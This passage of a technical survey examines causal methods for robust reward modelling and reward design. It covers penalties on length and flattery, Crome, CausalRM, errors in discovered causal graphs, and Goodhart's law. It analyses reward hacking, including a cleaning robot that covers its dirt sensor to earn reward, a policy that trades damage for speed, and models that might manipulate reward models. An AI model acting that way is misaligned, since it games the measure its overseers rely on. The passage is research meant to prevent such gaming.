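This requires a record of every confounder z, but chatbot logs don't normally record what users are trying to achieve. Fokoué also suggests assigning answer templates at random, so that the format doesn't depend on the content. He would use the template as an instrument, a variable that affects preferences only through the quality of the answer. A template fails this condition because raters can see the format and may like it for its own sake. Randomizing templates would still show how much format alone sways raters.

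### A penalty on the unwanted attribute

The corrections researchers have proposed for language models start from a causal graph they draw themselves. In this graph, some attributes of an answer determine its true quality, and others, such as length or flattery, are only correlated with people's preferences. The reward model should respond only to the attributes that determine quality.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, express this as an invariance condition:

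r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′

T is the question with its answer, Z is an unwanted attribute such as length or flattery, and T(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had been z. Changing Z alone should not change the reward.

Checking the condition directly would require both versions of every text. Wang and colleagues instead use a consequence of it that holds in their graph, which is that the reward should be statistically independent of Z. They sort answers into bins, for example by length, and add a penalty for differences between the bins:

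L = L_pref + λ Σ MMD(P_m(r), P_m′(r))

P_m(r) is the distribution of rewards in bin m, and the sum runs over all pairs of bins. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how different two distributions are and is zero when they are the same. A person chooses λ, the attribute and the bins.

Wang and colleagues point out that independence is a weaker condition than invariance. It can also be the wrong condition. Suppose half of all answers are accurate, and 80 per cent of accurate answers are long, compared with 20 per cent of inaccurate ones. A reward of 1 for accurate answers and 0 for inaccurate ones satisfies invariance, since padding an answer doesn't change its accuracy. But the average reward is 0.8 for long answers and 0.2 for short ones, so the penalty pushes training away from this correct reward. Independence follows from invariance only if nothing else links length to accuracy.

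Wang and colleagues also tested a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. If all preferred answers are accurate and all rejected ones inaccurate, the accuracy reward no longer incurs a penalty.

Their experiment on flattery fits this analysis. They added "Yes, you are right." to 80 per cent of preferred answers and 20 per cent of rejected ones. They then trained language models on each reward and sampled 50 answers per test question. With the standard reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 93 per cent of the questions. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 63 per cent and the conditional one to 20 per cent. However, the user in their template always suggests the correct answer, so the phrase is true. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can suppress a phrase, but not that it can separate flattery from honest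 agreement.

In another test, the researchers selected reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular topic, and trained models to classify them as positive or negative. With restaurant reviews that mentioned prices, the conditional penalty reduced a measure of bias from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy from 71 to 99 per cent. With film reviews, the conditional penalty lowered average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic from 74 to 58 per cent, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 88 per cent. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work, so a designer would have to try both penalties.

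They also applied the penalty to 60 groups of demographic terms. A score for discrimination in the model's decisions fell from 0.121 with the standard reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. In every experiment, a person named the attribute in advance, and a penalty on one attribute, such as length, does not stop the model from rewarding others, such as bullet points or a confident tone.

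### Rewritten answers and irrelevant questions

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) introduces Crome, a method that uses a list of wanted attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and doesn't need a list of unwanted ones. A language model writes the list, then rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one attribute while changing as little else as possible. Each original and its rewrite form a new training pair, with the better version labelled as preferred.

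A second set of pairs teaches the reward model what to ignore. Crome takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so the pair gets the label "tie", however much the answers differ in length or style. With Δ for the difference between the two rewards, the loss is

L = L_pref + λ Σ −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The second term sums over the tied pairs and is lowest when Δ = 0. The researchers set λ to 1. (The published formula has a minus sign before λ, which would reward the model for separating tied answers and must be a misprint.)

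On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Crome raised average accuracy from the standard model's 81.2 per cent to 87.8 per cent, using Gemma-2-9B and a version of the reward model that compares two answers directly. An earlier method that also adds training pairs reached 82.5 per cent. Crome gained between 8 and 10 points each on safety, reasoning and difficult chat questions, but it did not improve on easy chat questions, where the standard model already scored 98 per cent. When answers were changed in ways that preserve their meaning, such as paraphrases or irrelevant additions, Crome did better than the earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of change, though its accuracy was still about a fifth lower than on the unchanged answers.

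Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to each question. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Crome's choice 45 per cent of the time and the standard reward model's 22 per cent of the time; the rest were ties.

The tied pairs don't guarantee invariance where it matters. Consider the reward

r = relevance × (accuracy + length)

Two irrelevant answers both get zero, so this reward treats every tied pair correctly. It also ranks the rewritten pairs correctly, as long as the rewrites don't change the length. But it gives relevant answers a higher score when they are padded. The test results suggest that the networks don't fully learn this reward, perhaps because a simpler rule fits the ties just as well.

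Crome's theorem about recovering the true reward from rewritten answers assumes that changing a wanted attribute never changes an unwanted one. Srivastava and colleagues note that this can fail, since the length of a response can change with its clarity, and they designed the tied pairs partly to deal with such cases. Crome's causal knowledge comes from the language model's list. If the list leaves out something people value, the reward model can learn to value it only from the original comparisons.

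### Splitting the representation in two

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, which goes furthest towards learning the distinction between wanted and unwanted attributes from data, as nobody names either kind during training. The method maps h, a language model's internal summary of the question and answer, to two lists of numbers. The first, z_c, has 128 entries and should contain what determines the reward. The second, z_n, has 512 and should contain everything else. The reward is a weighted sum of the entries of z_c alone.

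Training minimises

L_pref + λ₁KL(z_c) + λ₂KL(z_n) + λ₃‖h − ĥ‖² − λ₄L_adv

The KL terms limit how much information each list can hold. The squared term requires that a small network can reconstruct h from both lists together, which keeps the method from just discarding information. L_adv is the error of an adversary, another small network that predicts people's preferences from z_n. The adversary is trained to reduce this error, while the rest of the system is trained to increase it.

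This objective separates features that predict preferences from those that don't, but spurious features can also predict preferences. Suppose length predicts the labels in the training data. L_pref then favours putting length into z_c, where it improves the predictions, and the adversarial term favours removing it from z_n, where it would help the adversary. Both terms therefore push a spurious correlate into z_c, which determines the reward. The limit on information in z_c could remove length if it were redundant, but it could equally keep length and drop a more complicated measure of quality.

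The experiments turned out better than this argument would suggest. Yang and colleagues added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the preferred answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones in a set of dialogues. Where only one of the two answers had the prefix, it was the preferred one 16 times as often as the rejected one. In the test data, the prefix was equally common in both:

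| Reward model | Accuracy with the planted prefix | Change from clean training and test data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | −11.4 points |
| InfoRM (one list with limited information) | 66.8% | −4.0 points |
| Wang and colleagues' penalty, aimed at the prefix | 67.1% | not given |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 points |

CausalRM thus did better than a method that used knowledge of the prefix. Its accuracy fell to 67.3 per cent without the adversary, so the adversary helped, although it isn't clear from the objective why. On mathematical problems, the average reward for correct solutions hardly varied with their length. Its standard deviation across length groups was 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the penalty aimed at length.

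The gains carried over to language models trained on these rewards. On the main mathematical tests, the model trained with CausalRM solved 74.0 per cent of problems, compared with 67.8 per cent with the standard reward model and 72.5 per cent with the best alternative. The researchers also changed the final answer in solutions, and CausalRM's reward responded more strongly than those of the other reward models. The final answer ought to affect the reward, so this intervention rules out the possibility that CausalRM is merely insensitive to everything.

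CausalRM therefore differs from the other methods more in training than in testing, where the researchers chose length and one planted phrase as the attributes to check. It also produces less than a causal graph. Yang and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, the data determine z_c only up to an invertible transformation, which can mix its entries in any reversible way. No entry needs to correspond to accuracy or clarity, and a designer can't tell from z_n that length is spurious. The method assumes that the two kinds of factors can be separated, and the researchers acknowledge that recovering true causal mechanisms from observed preferences alone remains an open problem.

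### When length is both a bias and a benefit

Length is the most common example of a spurious attribute in this research, but it isn't always spurious. A repair guide needs enough words to cover every step. Suppose raters value each step at 1 and also add 0.5 to any long answer because it looks thorough:

| Answer | Steps covered | Raters' reward | Reward without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words, complete | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
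| 400 words, padded | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 100 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Length affects the raters here both by making room for more steps, which people want, and by giving an impression of thoroughness, which the designer wants to ignore. The invariance condition doesn't distinguish between these two effects. Its meaning depends on how the 100-word answer would have been extended to 400 words. The condition correctly removes the 0.5 if the extra words are padding, but if they are the three missing steps, it requires the same reward for the complete and incomplete guides.

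Wang and colleagues' penalty cannot distinguish these cases because it receives only the word counts. It puts both 400-word answers in the same bin and pushes that bin's rewards towards those of the short answers. If most long answers are complete, the penalty removes an advantage they deserve. In the researchers' length experiment, larger values of λ moved shorter answers up the ranking. That is an improvement if the standard model overvalued length, but a length-invariant reward would favour neither long nor short answers.

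Crome allows more reward for useful length. When its language model adds a missing step to an answer, Crome labels the longer version "preferred", and it uses ties only for answers that are irrelevant to their question. CausalRM could also separate the effect of completeness from that of word count if the language model represents the two separately. Both results depend on what a language model has learned to distinguish.

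To remove only the unwanted path, a designer has to vary the length while holding the number of steps fixed. This requires the designer to measure completeness and decide that it is a good reason to prefer an answer. The comparisons reflect the effects of both paths but don't show which one the raters would defend if asked. Wang and colleagues claim to learn "true" causality, and explain in a footnote that "true" means what the user believes is true. An experiment that padded some answers and added steps to others could measure the two effects separately, but someone would still have to choose which of them to remove.

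## When the discovered graph is wrong

A reward model can learn to reward length without anyone drawing a causal graph. When a method does discover a graph and builds the reward from it, a designer can trace each wrong arrow to its effect on what the agent pursues. The gripper can illustrate the main kinds of error:

| Error in the graph | Example | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parent of the reward | No arrow from damage to the reward | The robot can break things without penalty |
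| Extra parent of the reward | An arrow from vibration to the reward | Shaking the hand may earn reward |
| Reversed arrow | Vibration → grip instead of grip → vibration | A bonus for causes of success goes to shaking |
| Missing arrow further upstream | No arrow from grip to lift | The reward for lifting is still correct, but gripping earns no bonus |

The method matters too. Under Shi and Knox's coverage rule, for instance, a false arrow can delete a term that people want.

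An extra parent is often easier to correct than a missing one. An arrow from a variable into the reward only allows the reward to depend on that variable, and fitting then sets the weight. With enough varied data, the weight on an irrelevant variable shrinks towards zero. If the arrow is missing, the reward can't use the variable. Omitting a real parent can also put weight on an irrelevant one. A reward fitted to success with both lift and vibration as inputs gives vibration a weight of zero, but if the graph omits grip and lift, the weight on vibration rises to 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48.

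### A rare cause that a penalty removes

Suppose the true reward for an episode is 2x − 5y, where x measures the work done and y is 1 if the robot damages something and 0 otherwise. Under the policy that gathered the data, x averages 1, and damage occurs in 1 per cent of episodes, independently of x. The best reward function without y is 2x − 0.05, in which the constant accounts for the average cost of damage. It is wrong by 0.05 in most episodes and by 4.95 in the rare ones with damage, so leaving y out adds

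5² × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.25

to the mean squared error. If the sparsity penalty charges more than 0.25 for an arrow, the method removes y. Training then finds a policy that works twice as fast and always causes damage:

| Policy | Average x | Episodes with damage | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one that gathered the data | 1 | 1% | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| The trained one | 2 | 100% | 3.95 | −1 |

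The learned reward is correct on average for the first policy and off by almost 5 for the second. Keeping the arrow from a cause with weight w that occurs with probability p improves the fit by w²p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is tiny. The harm from dropping the arrow depends on how often the trained policy makes the cause occur, and that frequency isn't in the data.

The threshold is also arbitrary, because multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the task unchanged but raises the 0.25 to 25, which could keep the arrow in the graph. If the penalty is a fixed amount added to the average error, more episodes from the same policy won't restore the arrow. Some scores use a penalty that shrinks relative to the data, and a long enough log would then restore it. A log of only 100 episodes has a 37 per cent chance of containing no damage, and no algorithm can find the effect of a variable that never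 changes. In GRD's Swimmer results, a stronger penalty also removed arrows that the reward model needed.

A weak penalty can leave irrelevant variables in the reward function. Suppose the log has 10,000 episodes, the rewards have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and an irrelevant variable v has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the method keeps v, its fitted weight will typically be off by about 0.1. That error changes the rewards in the log by only about 0.01, but a policy that can move v by 50 units can gain 5 units of reward without doing the task any better. The policy that spun the arm in Tien and colleagues' study exploited a weight of this sort.

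### One environment, two graphs

The data-gathering policy can thus determine which graph fits best. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, work this out for a small decision process with two features that predict the reward. The first feature is noisy but works everywhere, and it fails with probability p. The second is perfect in the state the agent usually reaches but useless in another state, which the agent reaches only by choosing correctly n times in a row. If a share q of the episodes goes through the second state, the best linear prediction gives the first feature a weight of

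q/(p + q − pq)

With p = 0.1 and n = 10, a random policy has a q of roughly 0.001. The first feature then gets a weight of 0.01 and the second gets 0.99. If half the episodes went through the rare state, the weights would be 0.91 and 0.18.

Volodin and colleagues therefore define the correct graph as the one with the lowest prediction error under the worst policy. This favours the first feature, whose error never exceeds p. In their example, the definition still allows some weight on the second feature, because when the first has a weight of 1, any weight between 0 and 2p on the second gives the same worst-case error. A sparsity penalty would break the tie.

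The definition also concerns prediction, not causation. A correlate that no policy can separate from success would satisfy it without causing success. This may be acceptable for reward design. If the gripper could shake its hand only by lifting, rewarding vibration would do no harm until a new motor let it shake its hand without lifting.

### Contact, pixels and effects that cancel

Some relations hold only in certain states. *Causal Process Models* (Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of billiard balls, which affect one another only when they collide. A fixed graph needs an arrow between every pair of balls that could collide, so it is dense even though almost all its arrows are inactive at any moment. An algorithm that assigns each arrow one strength may also miss the relation. Suppose a hand moves left or right at random and pushes an object along with it whenever they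 touch, which is 2 per cent of the time. A fixed-strength arrow from hand to object explains only 2 per cent of the variance in the object's movement, while an arrow that switches on at contact explains all of it.

The model of Orujlu and colleagues uses trained agents to decide at each time step which objects interact. It predicted simulated physical interactions better than models with dense graphs, especially over longer periods, assuming that each interaction involves exactly two objects. However, the model is meant for prediction, and a designer who needs a single list of reward terms still has to decide whether to include an arrow that is active 2 per cent of the time. That choice can matter a lot, since CRWM's success rate fell by more than half when its researchers removed state-dependent strengths.

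Camera images pose a more basic problem because changing a pixel doesn't lift an object. The object's position affects both the pixels and the reward, so it is a hidden confounder. An algorithm has to recover the objects from the image before it can look for causes of the reward.

Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, built simulated worlds to measure how hard causal discovery is. In one, heavier blocks push lighter ones, so a model has to work out the order of the weights. In the other, changing the colour of one object can change the colours of others according to a graph the experimenter chooses. Most of the networks produce no explicit graph, so Ke and colleagues scored them on predicting the results of interventions. With three blocks, the best type of network, which has a separate module for each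 object, scored over 90 on predictions ten steps ahead. With five blocks, which have 10 pairwise relations instead of 3, it scored 50. Long causal chains were also harder than isolated pairs.

Many networks had relatively good prediction scores in the block world, but when Ke and colleagues used them to plan moves towards a target arrangement, most did only slightly better than random actions, especially with more blocks. Networks newer than these 2021 ones may recognise objects better, but prediction scores alone wouldn't show whether they plan better.

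Even with the right variables, two effects can cancel out. Suppose each extra unit of arm speed adds two lifts a minute but also causes one more slip, which prevents two lifts. Speed and lifts are unrelated in the log, which violates the faithfulness assumption, so the PC algorithm deletes the line between them. A bonus based on the resulting graph would ignore speed, although a robot that learned to hold on at high speed would lift more.

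Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, note that faithfulness is untestable but that exact cancellation is unlikely when arrow strengths are independent random numbers. Skilled behaviour isn't random, however, and an operator who squeezes heavy objects harder may lift them as often as light ones, so that weight seems not to affect success. Effects that only nearly cancel can also leave an arrow undetected in a log of ordinary length.

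### How discovery methods do on benchmarks

Researchers usually test discovery algorithms on simulated data because they seldom know the true graph of a real system. Reisach and colleagues found that simulated data can contain unintended clues to the true graph. In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise, so variance tends to increase from causes to effects. They measured this with "varsortability", the share of causal paths whose last variable has a higher variance than the first. Chance level is 0.5, and the linear simulations averaged above 0.94.

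NOTEARS can exploit this pattern because it minimises squared error. Suppose A causes B, with B = A + noise, and both A and the noise have a variance of 1. The total squared error for each direction depends on the units of A:

| Units of A | Error for A → B | Error for B → A | Chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | A → B (correct) |
| Ten times smaller, so the numbers are ten times larger | 100 + 1 = 101 | 2 + 50 = 52 | B → A (wrong) |

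Reisach and colleagues wrote a simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On the simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and a related method, GOLEM. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, the baseline did no better than a random order, and NOTEARS and GOLEM recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class. In a real dataset on protein signalling, varsortability, which measures how well the order of the variances matches the causal order, was 0.57, close to chance. Rescaled simulations can still contain information about the causal order, because correlations between neighbours tend to grow along a causal chain.

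Reward terms are measured in different units, such as newtons, metres and radians, so the choice of units could easily affect the direction of arrows in a graph used for reward design. Methods that take the direction from time order, such as GRD, avoid this problem. CRWM does not allow cycles, however, so it sometimes has to choose between two directions, and the units could affect that choice unless the researchers rescaled the variables first.

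*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared classical, neural and pretrained discovery methods on 1,200 causal models: 1,000 synthetic models, 100 of everyday operational processes, and 100 based on scientific formulas. The rankings changed substantially between these groups and again on real data, and no method was best everywhere. Extra samples and interventions helped some methods more than others. Pretrained networks have a further weakness, which is that they may score well because their training data resembled the test. This concern applies to both networks tried in CRWM, LimiX and AVICI, so swapping one for the other can't reveal the problem.

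On real data, results are modest even for two variables. *FoundCause* (2026), a paper on another pretrained network, reports a test on the Tübingen pairs, a collection of real measurements in which the task is to tell cause from effect. Two specialised methods chose the right direction for 60.3 per cent of the pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With the benchmark's own weighting of the pairs, their accuracy was about 70 per cent.

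Reward design needs variables that still predict success when behaviour changes. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested something close to this, according to *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025). They used PC, FCI and a third method to find causal parents in 16 real datasets. On data from new settings, predictions from those parents were no better than predictions from all the variables. These datasets may not have met the methods' assumptions, but the same could be true of a designer's log.

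Time-series benchmarks are closer to reinforcement-learning data, but their results favor different methods. In *CausalDynamics* (2025), which has over 5,300 graphs, simpler methods beat many deep-learning ones, especially when there were many variables. Deep-learning methods did best in *CausalCompass* (2026), which tests methods on data that violate their assumptions. However, *CausalCompass* increased each violation until a simple linear method was close to guessing, which may have put that method at a disadvantage.

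In *TCD-Arena*, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) ran about 30 million tests of ten time-series causal discovery methods. They gradually increased the severity of 33 violations of the methods' assumptions, including hidden confounders, measurement noise, cancelling effects and effects close to zero. Different methods were robust to different violations, so to choose a method, a designer would have to know which assumptions the logged data violate.

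The usual scores also treat all arrows alike. Structural Hamming distance counts how many arrows someone would have to add, remove or reverse to correct the graph. A graph missing only the arrow from damage to the reward has a distance of 1, the same as a graph missing only a trivial arrow.

### Rewards that send an agent to test the graph

An agent can gather the data that the log lacks. Volodin and colleagues alternate between fitting a linear causal model and training an agent on a reward designed to prove that model wrong. They propose three such rewards:

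- To test an arrow from feature fᵢ to feature fⱼ that supposedly raises fⱼ, the agent gets fᵢ − fⱼ, so it looks for cases where fᵢ is high and fⱼ is low.
- To test a single feature, the agent gets −|fᵢ − x| for bringing it to a chosen value x, plus a term that discourages it from changing anything else.
- To test the whole model, the agent gets the model's squared prediction error.

The grid world has food, which restores the agent's health, and keys, which open chests that give a reward. On two of the maps, the agent usually picks up a key before it eats, so the model learns that holding keys improves health. The first kind of test rewards the agent for having keys and poor health, which it can easily achieve by not eating. The error-based reward can lead the agent to open a chest, using up the key, and then eat without one.

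On the map with a fixed layout, the median number of episodes needed to find the true causes of health fell with more tests of single arrows or the whole model. The error-based reward worked best there because it doesn't require choosing the right arrow or feature to test. On a larger map, agents sometimes found the correct graph with interventions but never without them. On a map with randomly placed items, random behaviour was enough.

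The method requires a lot of training for such small worlds. The researchers ran 8,000 episodes on the fixed map and 50,000 on the larger one, and each test requires training the agent on a new reward. With 20 variables there are 380 possible arrows, so testing each one would soon become impractical. A person also wrote the features, including combinations that let a linear model represent the truth.

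The tests can also suffer from reward hacking. In one version of the second test, Volodin and colleagues penalised the agent for changing the averages and variances of the other features. The penalty failed because the agent found a new way to produce the same statistics. Deng and colleagues distinguish hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant, from soft ones, which change its distribution but keep some of its dependence on other variables. An agent trained on a test reward usually performs something closer to a soft intervention, and it may change several variables at once.

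In the damage example, testing existing arrows wouldn't help because the arrow from damage is missing. An agent rewarded for prediction error would quickly find the missing arrow if the true reward is one of the predicted variables. The squared error is about 24.5 in an episode with damage and 0.0025 in one without, so the agent would learn to break things, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a hospital. The same reward also attracts the agent to unpredictable things like the noisy TV.

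A simulator makes checking easier. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examines correlations in recorded episodes that are suspected of coming from a third variable. It replays the episodes in two simulated environments with that variable held constant, and counts a correlation as spurious only if it disappears in the replay and a statistical test on the original data also indicates that it is spurious. This requires software that can set the variable directly. The disappearance alone also doesn't distinguish a common cause from an intermediate step. For example, if grip causes success only by enabling the lift, holding the lift constant removes the correlation between grip and success, even though grip is a cause.

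Effects that cancel out can also stay hidden during an intervention. If the robot sets its arm speed at random, the average number of lifts is still the same at every speed. To reveal the two effects, someone has to vary the speed while preventing slips, and they would need to suspect already that slips are involved.

### Updating the graph during training

Cai and colleagues update the graph while the agent learns its task. Their agent repairs faults in a simulated communication network with 50 devices and 18 types of alarm, where one fault can trigger others. After the agent acts on one alarm, the method compares what happened to the other alarms with a prediction of what would have happened without that action. It draws arrows to the alarms that changed, then removes arrows that don't improve the fit enough to outweigh the sparsity penalty.

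The initial graph, learned from 2,000 passive observations, had an F1 score of 0.64. Updating raised this to about 0.84. A random starting graph reached 0.7 after only 20 episodes and ended with nearly the same score. But the final graph still lacked about 17 per cent of the true arrows, and about 15 per cent of its arrows were false.

Errors like these can persist because the agent also uses the graph to rule out actions while it collects data. If the agent rules out the right repair because an arrow is missing, it will seldom try that repair and so will gather little evidence for the arrow.

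Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how much return the agent loses by using a wrong graph, but the bound is too loose to be reassuring. Even if the graph is correct, the bound is at least R_max/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest absolute value of a reward. With γ = 0.99, that is 10,000 times R_max, whereas the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200 times R_max.

Cai and colleagues don't use the updated graph to rebuild the reward. A designer who did would change the agent's goal during training, and some of what the agent had learned would become obsolete.

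Updating also works only if the old and new data together separate the causes. In the damage example, the trained policy causes damage in every episode, so y is always 1 in its data. From that data alone, the arrow cannot be detected, just as if damage never happened, and the fitted constant absorbs the loss of 5. Combining the two datasets in equal parts makes y vary. If x also varies within each dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.5, leaving y out adds about 3.2 to the squared error, and the arrow can probably be detected again.

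But suppose x is almost exactly 1 in the old data and 2 in the new. Damage then rises almost perfectly in step with x, and leaving y out adds only about 0.12, even less than before. The method would keep only the arrow from x and fit a weight of about −3, wrongly attributing the damage to the work. An agent trained on this reward would stop working. A few fast episodes without damage would correct the mistake, but the update procedure doesn't ensure that the agent produces them.

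All of this assumes that someone still measures the true reward during training.

### Keeping several graphs

A designer could also keep several graphs that fit the data about equally well. In a footnote, Volodin and colleagues suggest keeping the k best models and judging them by whether at least one predicts the data, but they don't test this. They do fit the model to different subsets of the data and use disagreement among the resulting models to choose which arrows to test. On their fixed map, this worked better than choosing arrows at random.

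In the damage example, the designer might keep one graph with the arrow from y and one without. The original policy gets a reward of 1.95 under both graphs. The trained policy gets 3.95 under one and −1 under the other, so the designer can see the risk before anyone deploys it. If the agent instead trained on the lower of the two rewards, it would have no reason to cause damage.

This caution can make the agent avoid something harmless if a candidate graph contains a false arrow with a negative weight. The number of candidates also grows quickly with the number of possible parents of the reward, and 20 possible parents give over a million possible sets. Each candidate the designer keeps needs its own reward function, and the agent has to evaluate all of these functions during training.

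The way the designer combines the candidate graphs also matters. Stein and colleagues found that ensembles of discovery methods can be more robust than single methods, but their goal was a graph that is accurate overall. Suppose a log of 100 episodes contains one case of damage, and the designer draws new samples of 100 from it, with replacement, and fits a graph to each. About 37 per cent of the samples won't contain the damaged episode, and in many of the others the effect may be too small to outweigh the penalty. A majority vote could then remove the arrow, whereas taking the lowest reward across the graphs would preserve the warning if at least one graph includes the arrow.

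Agreement between candidate graphs is weak evidence if they all come from the same log or rely on the same assumption, such as the absence of hidden confounders. For example, if the log has no column for damage, none of the graphs can include it. *Causal-Audit* (2026) proposes assessing the risk of violated assumptions before running a discovery algorithm and returning no graph if the risk is too high. The designer would then have to choose the reward terms without a graph or collect better data first.

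## Why a correct causal graph does not settle what to reward

Even a causal graph with no errors describes only the causes of a target variable that someone chose beforehand. In GRD the target was the return, in CRWM it was a score for finished behaviour, and in reward modelling it is a person's choice between two answers. Causal discovery can find what influences the target, but nothing in the data shows whether the target measures what anyone wants.

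Each of these targets is a measurement, and a measurement usually has causes other than the thing it is meant to measure. A success rate depends on the robot's work and on the program that decides what counts as success. Both are real causes, so a perfect discovery algorithm would find them both.

### A robot that can cover its dirt sensor

Imagine a cleaning robot with a dirt sensor pointed at the floor. Its score is 1 if the sensor reads "clean" at the end of a round and 0 otherwise. The floor starts dirty, and vacuuming cleans it with probability 0.9. The robot can also drop a cloth over the sensor, which then reads "clean" whatever is on the floor. The correct graph has two routes to the score:

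vacuuming → dirt → reading → score

cloth → reading → score

| Action | Chance of a clean floor | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Vacuum | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cover the sensor | 0 | 1 |

The gripper's vibration predicted success, but setting it from outside changed nothing. Putting the cloth over the sensor raises the score from 0 to 1, so the cloth passes the test that vibration failed. CRWM, the method of Yang and colleagues, allows every reward term with a causal path to the score, so it would allow a term for covering the sensor as well as one for removing dirt. If the language model used the strengths of the arrows to guide the weights, it might even give the cloth the larger weight. Shi and Knox's upstream substitutes have the same weakness if the designer marks the reading as the outcome that matters.

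In practice, the language model would probably leave out the cloth, because CRWM also prompts it to choose terms that suit the task. But it would rely on the task description and its general knowledge to do so, since the graph contains no reason to treat the two routes differently.

A more accurate graph can make the list of reward terms worse. If nobody covered the sensor with the cloth while the log was recorded, the cloth never varied, so an algorithm would draw no arrow from it. Random experiments would reveal the arrow, and the path rule would then allow a reward for covering the sensor.

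The designer could change the target to the weight of the dust left on the floor after each round. The cloth has no path to that weight, so the rule excludes it. This is a good solution where weighing the dust is practical, but the new target didn't come from the graph. A person decided that the dust mattered and that the reading was only evidence about it. The weight is also a measurement, and a robot could lower it by pushing dust under a rug where nobody collects it.

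The designer can't determine the right target from the graph either. A technician testing lens covers could use the same robot, log and graph, but want the robot to put the cloth on the sensor and leave the dirt alone.

### What a causal graph does for Goodhart's law

The cloth is an example of Goodhart's law, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens. A correct causal graph prevents only part of one of them:

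| Type | Example with the cleaning robot | Does a correct graph prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The sensor makes random errors, so the rounds with the best readings are partly lucky | No |
| Extremal | Stronger suction removes more dirt, but at full power it also tears the carpet | No, the arrow from suction to dirt is correct |
| Causal: acting on a correlate | The robot plays the chime that normally follows a clean round | Yes, the chime has no path to the score |
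| Causal: setting the measure | The owner changes the reading by hand | No, the path is real |
| Adversarial | The robot covers the sensor to raise its own reward | No, the path is real |

In the regressional case, the measure M is the goal G plus random noise. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, a round with M = 4 has an expected G of 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player.

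In this simple model, choosing the highest M is still the best the designer can do, though the result is disappointing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the result can be worse, depending on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, which describes how often very large gaps occur. With a long tail, pushing the measure higher can harm the goal. A causal graph shows that an arrow exists but not how the errors around it are distributed.

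Extremal failures occur when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the relationship was observed. In Tien and colleagues' study, for example, a feeding robot's learned reward used a genuine cause but failed once the spoon had passed the patient's mouth. A designer could use a correct graph to choose which variables to test over a wider range, but someone would still have to run the tests.

The causal type is the one that discovery helps with. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* describes it as a non-causal relationship between proxy and goal, so that changing one may not affect the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may track quality only because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Length would then be the same kind of proxy as the gripper's vibration, and a correct graph would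 show that neither causes the goal.

But Manheim and Garrabrant's causal type is broader than this summary, because it includes cases where someone sets the measure directly, such as a teacher who changes students' grades. They point out that causal failures can occur even when someone understands the causes correctly. The teacher may know that changing the grades teaches nobody anything.

The adversarial type involves a second agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant's standard case is the cobra effect, named after a probably legendary bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In their model, the agent finds and changes a cause of the measure that was unobserved or constant when the regulator chose the measure. The cloth fits this description, since nobody had moved it while the designer was collecting data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*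 says its experiments probably didn't capture such behaviour, because its language models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and warns that its results might not hold for models that are.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A designer might avoid choosing a target by inferring the reward from what people do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, but many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Potential-based shaping adds infinitely many more reward functions that fit, one for each choice of Φ.

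People's comparisons have similar limits, which Skalse and colleagues analysed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Shaping changes the returns of all complete episodes from the same starting state by the same amount, so comparing those episodes cannot reveal Φ, but this ambiguity does no harm.

Other ambiguities matter more. Suppose a person vacuums the room a hundred times and never covers the sensor. This record fits both a wish for a clean floor and a wish for a clean reading. The causal graph can help because it shows what effects other actions would have had. If covering the sensor with a cloth would have produced a clean reading with less effort, and the person knew that, choosing to vacuum is evidence that they cared about the floor. But this inference depends on what the person knew and was able to do, which the graph of the room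 doesn't include.

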